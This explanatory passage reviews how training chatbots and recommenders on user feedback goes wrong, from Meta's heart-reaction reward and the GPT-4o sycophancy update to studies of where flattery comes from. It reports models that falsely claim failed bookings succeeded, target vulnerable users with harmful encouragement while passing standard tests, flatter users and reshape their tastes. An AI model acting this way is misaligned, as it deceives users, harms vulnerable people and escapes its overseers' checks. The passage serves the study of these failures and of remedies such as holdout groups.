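Meta saw a similar problem when it trained its Meta AI chatbot on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether someone will give an answer a heart, which Meta calls a "Love Reaction". Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

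Before training on the predictions, the team checked them against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the check couldn't show what would happen when it trained one to do so.

The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell on the team's measures, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3. The chatbot became more "bubbly", and with too much optimisation it learned to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

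People often used hearts to close a conversation warmly, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye. As predicted, such answers got more hearts. The mistake was treating a heart as a measure of a good answer. New data on hearts would not have revealed this, and the team found it by reading the answers and scoring them for helpfulness and safety. Using hearts as the measure also favoured answers that wrongly complied with harmful requests, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

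### Ratings that follow the prediction

A recommender can also influence the people who judge it, as in the experiments where people moved their own ratings towards a displayed prediction. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched.

Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars, but sees a predicted rating of four and moves a fifth of the way towards it, giving 3.2. The platform records an error of 0.8 stars when the real error was 1, understating it by 20%. If the platform learns from the new rating and next shows similar viewers 3.2, they will answer about 3.04. The bias shrinks as long as the system is optimised to predict ratings accurately.

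A system that tries to get *high* ratings has an incentive to display five stars instead, because the same viewer would then give 3.4 without the system finding a better film. A platform can prevent this by collecting ratings before it shows any prediction. It can also hide predictions from a random group of users to measure how much seeing them affects everyone else's answers.

### Changing the user to suit the score

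A recommender can influence the people who judge it even without showing them a number, because what people watch affects what they like. Krueger and co-authors (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a system changing the data it will later receive. A recommender's data come from its users, so if changing the users makes a high score easier to get, training contains an unintended incentive to change them.

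Suppose a user is satisfied with 60% of documentaries and 50% of angry political clips. After ten such clips, however, the user has acquired a taste for them and is satisfied with 90%. A system that considers only the next answer will show documentaries, and over 100 recommendations it will get 60 satisfied answers. A system that maximises the total will show the clips throughout:

10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.9 = 86

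The second system does better by changing the user, even though its designers aimed only for satisfaction and users answered every question sincerely. Google's satisfaction-trained recommender also counts later rewards, so in principle it has an incentive to change users, but its published tests don't show whether it does.

Carroll and co-authors showed in 2022 that recommenders trained on user feedback can acquire incentives to influence people in problematic ways. Their experiments and those of Krueger's group used simulations, so they don't show how often this happens on real platforms. A change in taste that makes someone easier to satisfy is also not always harmful. For example, someone might come to love jazz through recommendations. Whether the change is good depends on what the person would think of it on reflection, which a survey about only the latest item can't measure.

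### Learning to please a few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same danger in chatbots. The researchers trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

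In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of them were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. A platform's average ratings would reveal just as little, because harm confined to 2% of users can change an overall rate by at most two percentage points.

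Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

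The researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation and built the temptation into the simulated users, so the rates don't carry over to real users. They did show that, even with short conversations, a model can learn to target a small minority of users if one exists. When they tried to optimise over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The theory that longer planning makes manipulation worse is still plausible, but these experiments don't support it.

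### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a reward based on direct user approval contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

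The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward in training and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It did not publish a test of each change on its own, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs data contributed.

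Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update because of the users' response. The measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could therefore be expected to do well in the trial.

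By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to test for flattery before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The second promise matters more because testers may notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure, while a new test covers only a known one.

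### Where flattery comes from

Later research suggests that user approval is only one source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three openly documented language models through training, using three tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They tested each model before and after the stage in which it learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. That stage raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

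In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up a correct answer because the user objects. Models already defer to such claims before any training on feedback or example conversations. Giving up correct answers is largely absent at that point, but it appeared in every later version tested. Researchers may therefore disagree about where flattery comes from partly because they measure different things.

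Neither study used live thumbs data, so they don't rule out OpenAI's reward as a cause of flattery. Their results also fit the theory by Shapira and colleagues, in which training on a reward amplifies behaviour that a model already shows. The theory predicts little change when a behaviour is nearly universal. One of Yang's models agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before it learned from comparisons, which left little room for an increase. A company that stopped using thumbs data would remove one pressure towards flattery, but its model might still flatter people.

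### Judges the system cannot reach

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. Raters are also poor judges of what a particular user values, so a platform could use them to check for manipulation while still learning tastes from users.

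A holdout group that stays on the old ranking can help detect gradual changes in taste. After a year, the platform could show the same random set of items to this group and to people who had used the new ranking. If the new ranking's users rated angry political clips higher than the holdout group did, the ranking would have changed the tastes of the people evaluating it, and part of any rise in their satisfaction could come from that change. The platform would still have to explain the change to these users and ask whether they were glad of it.
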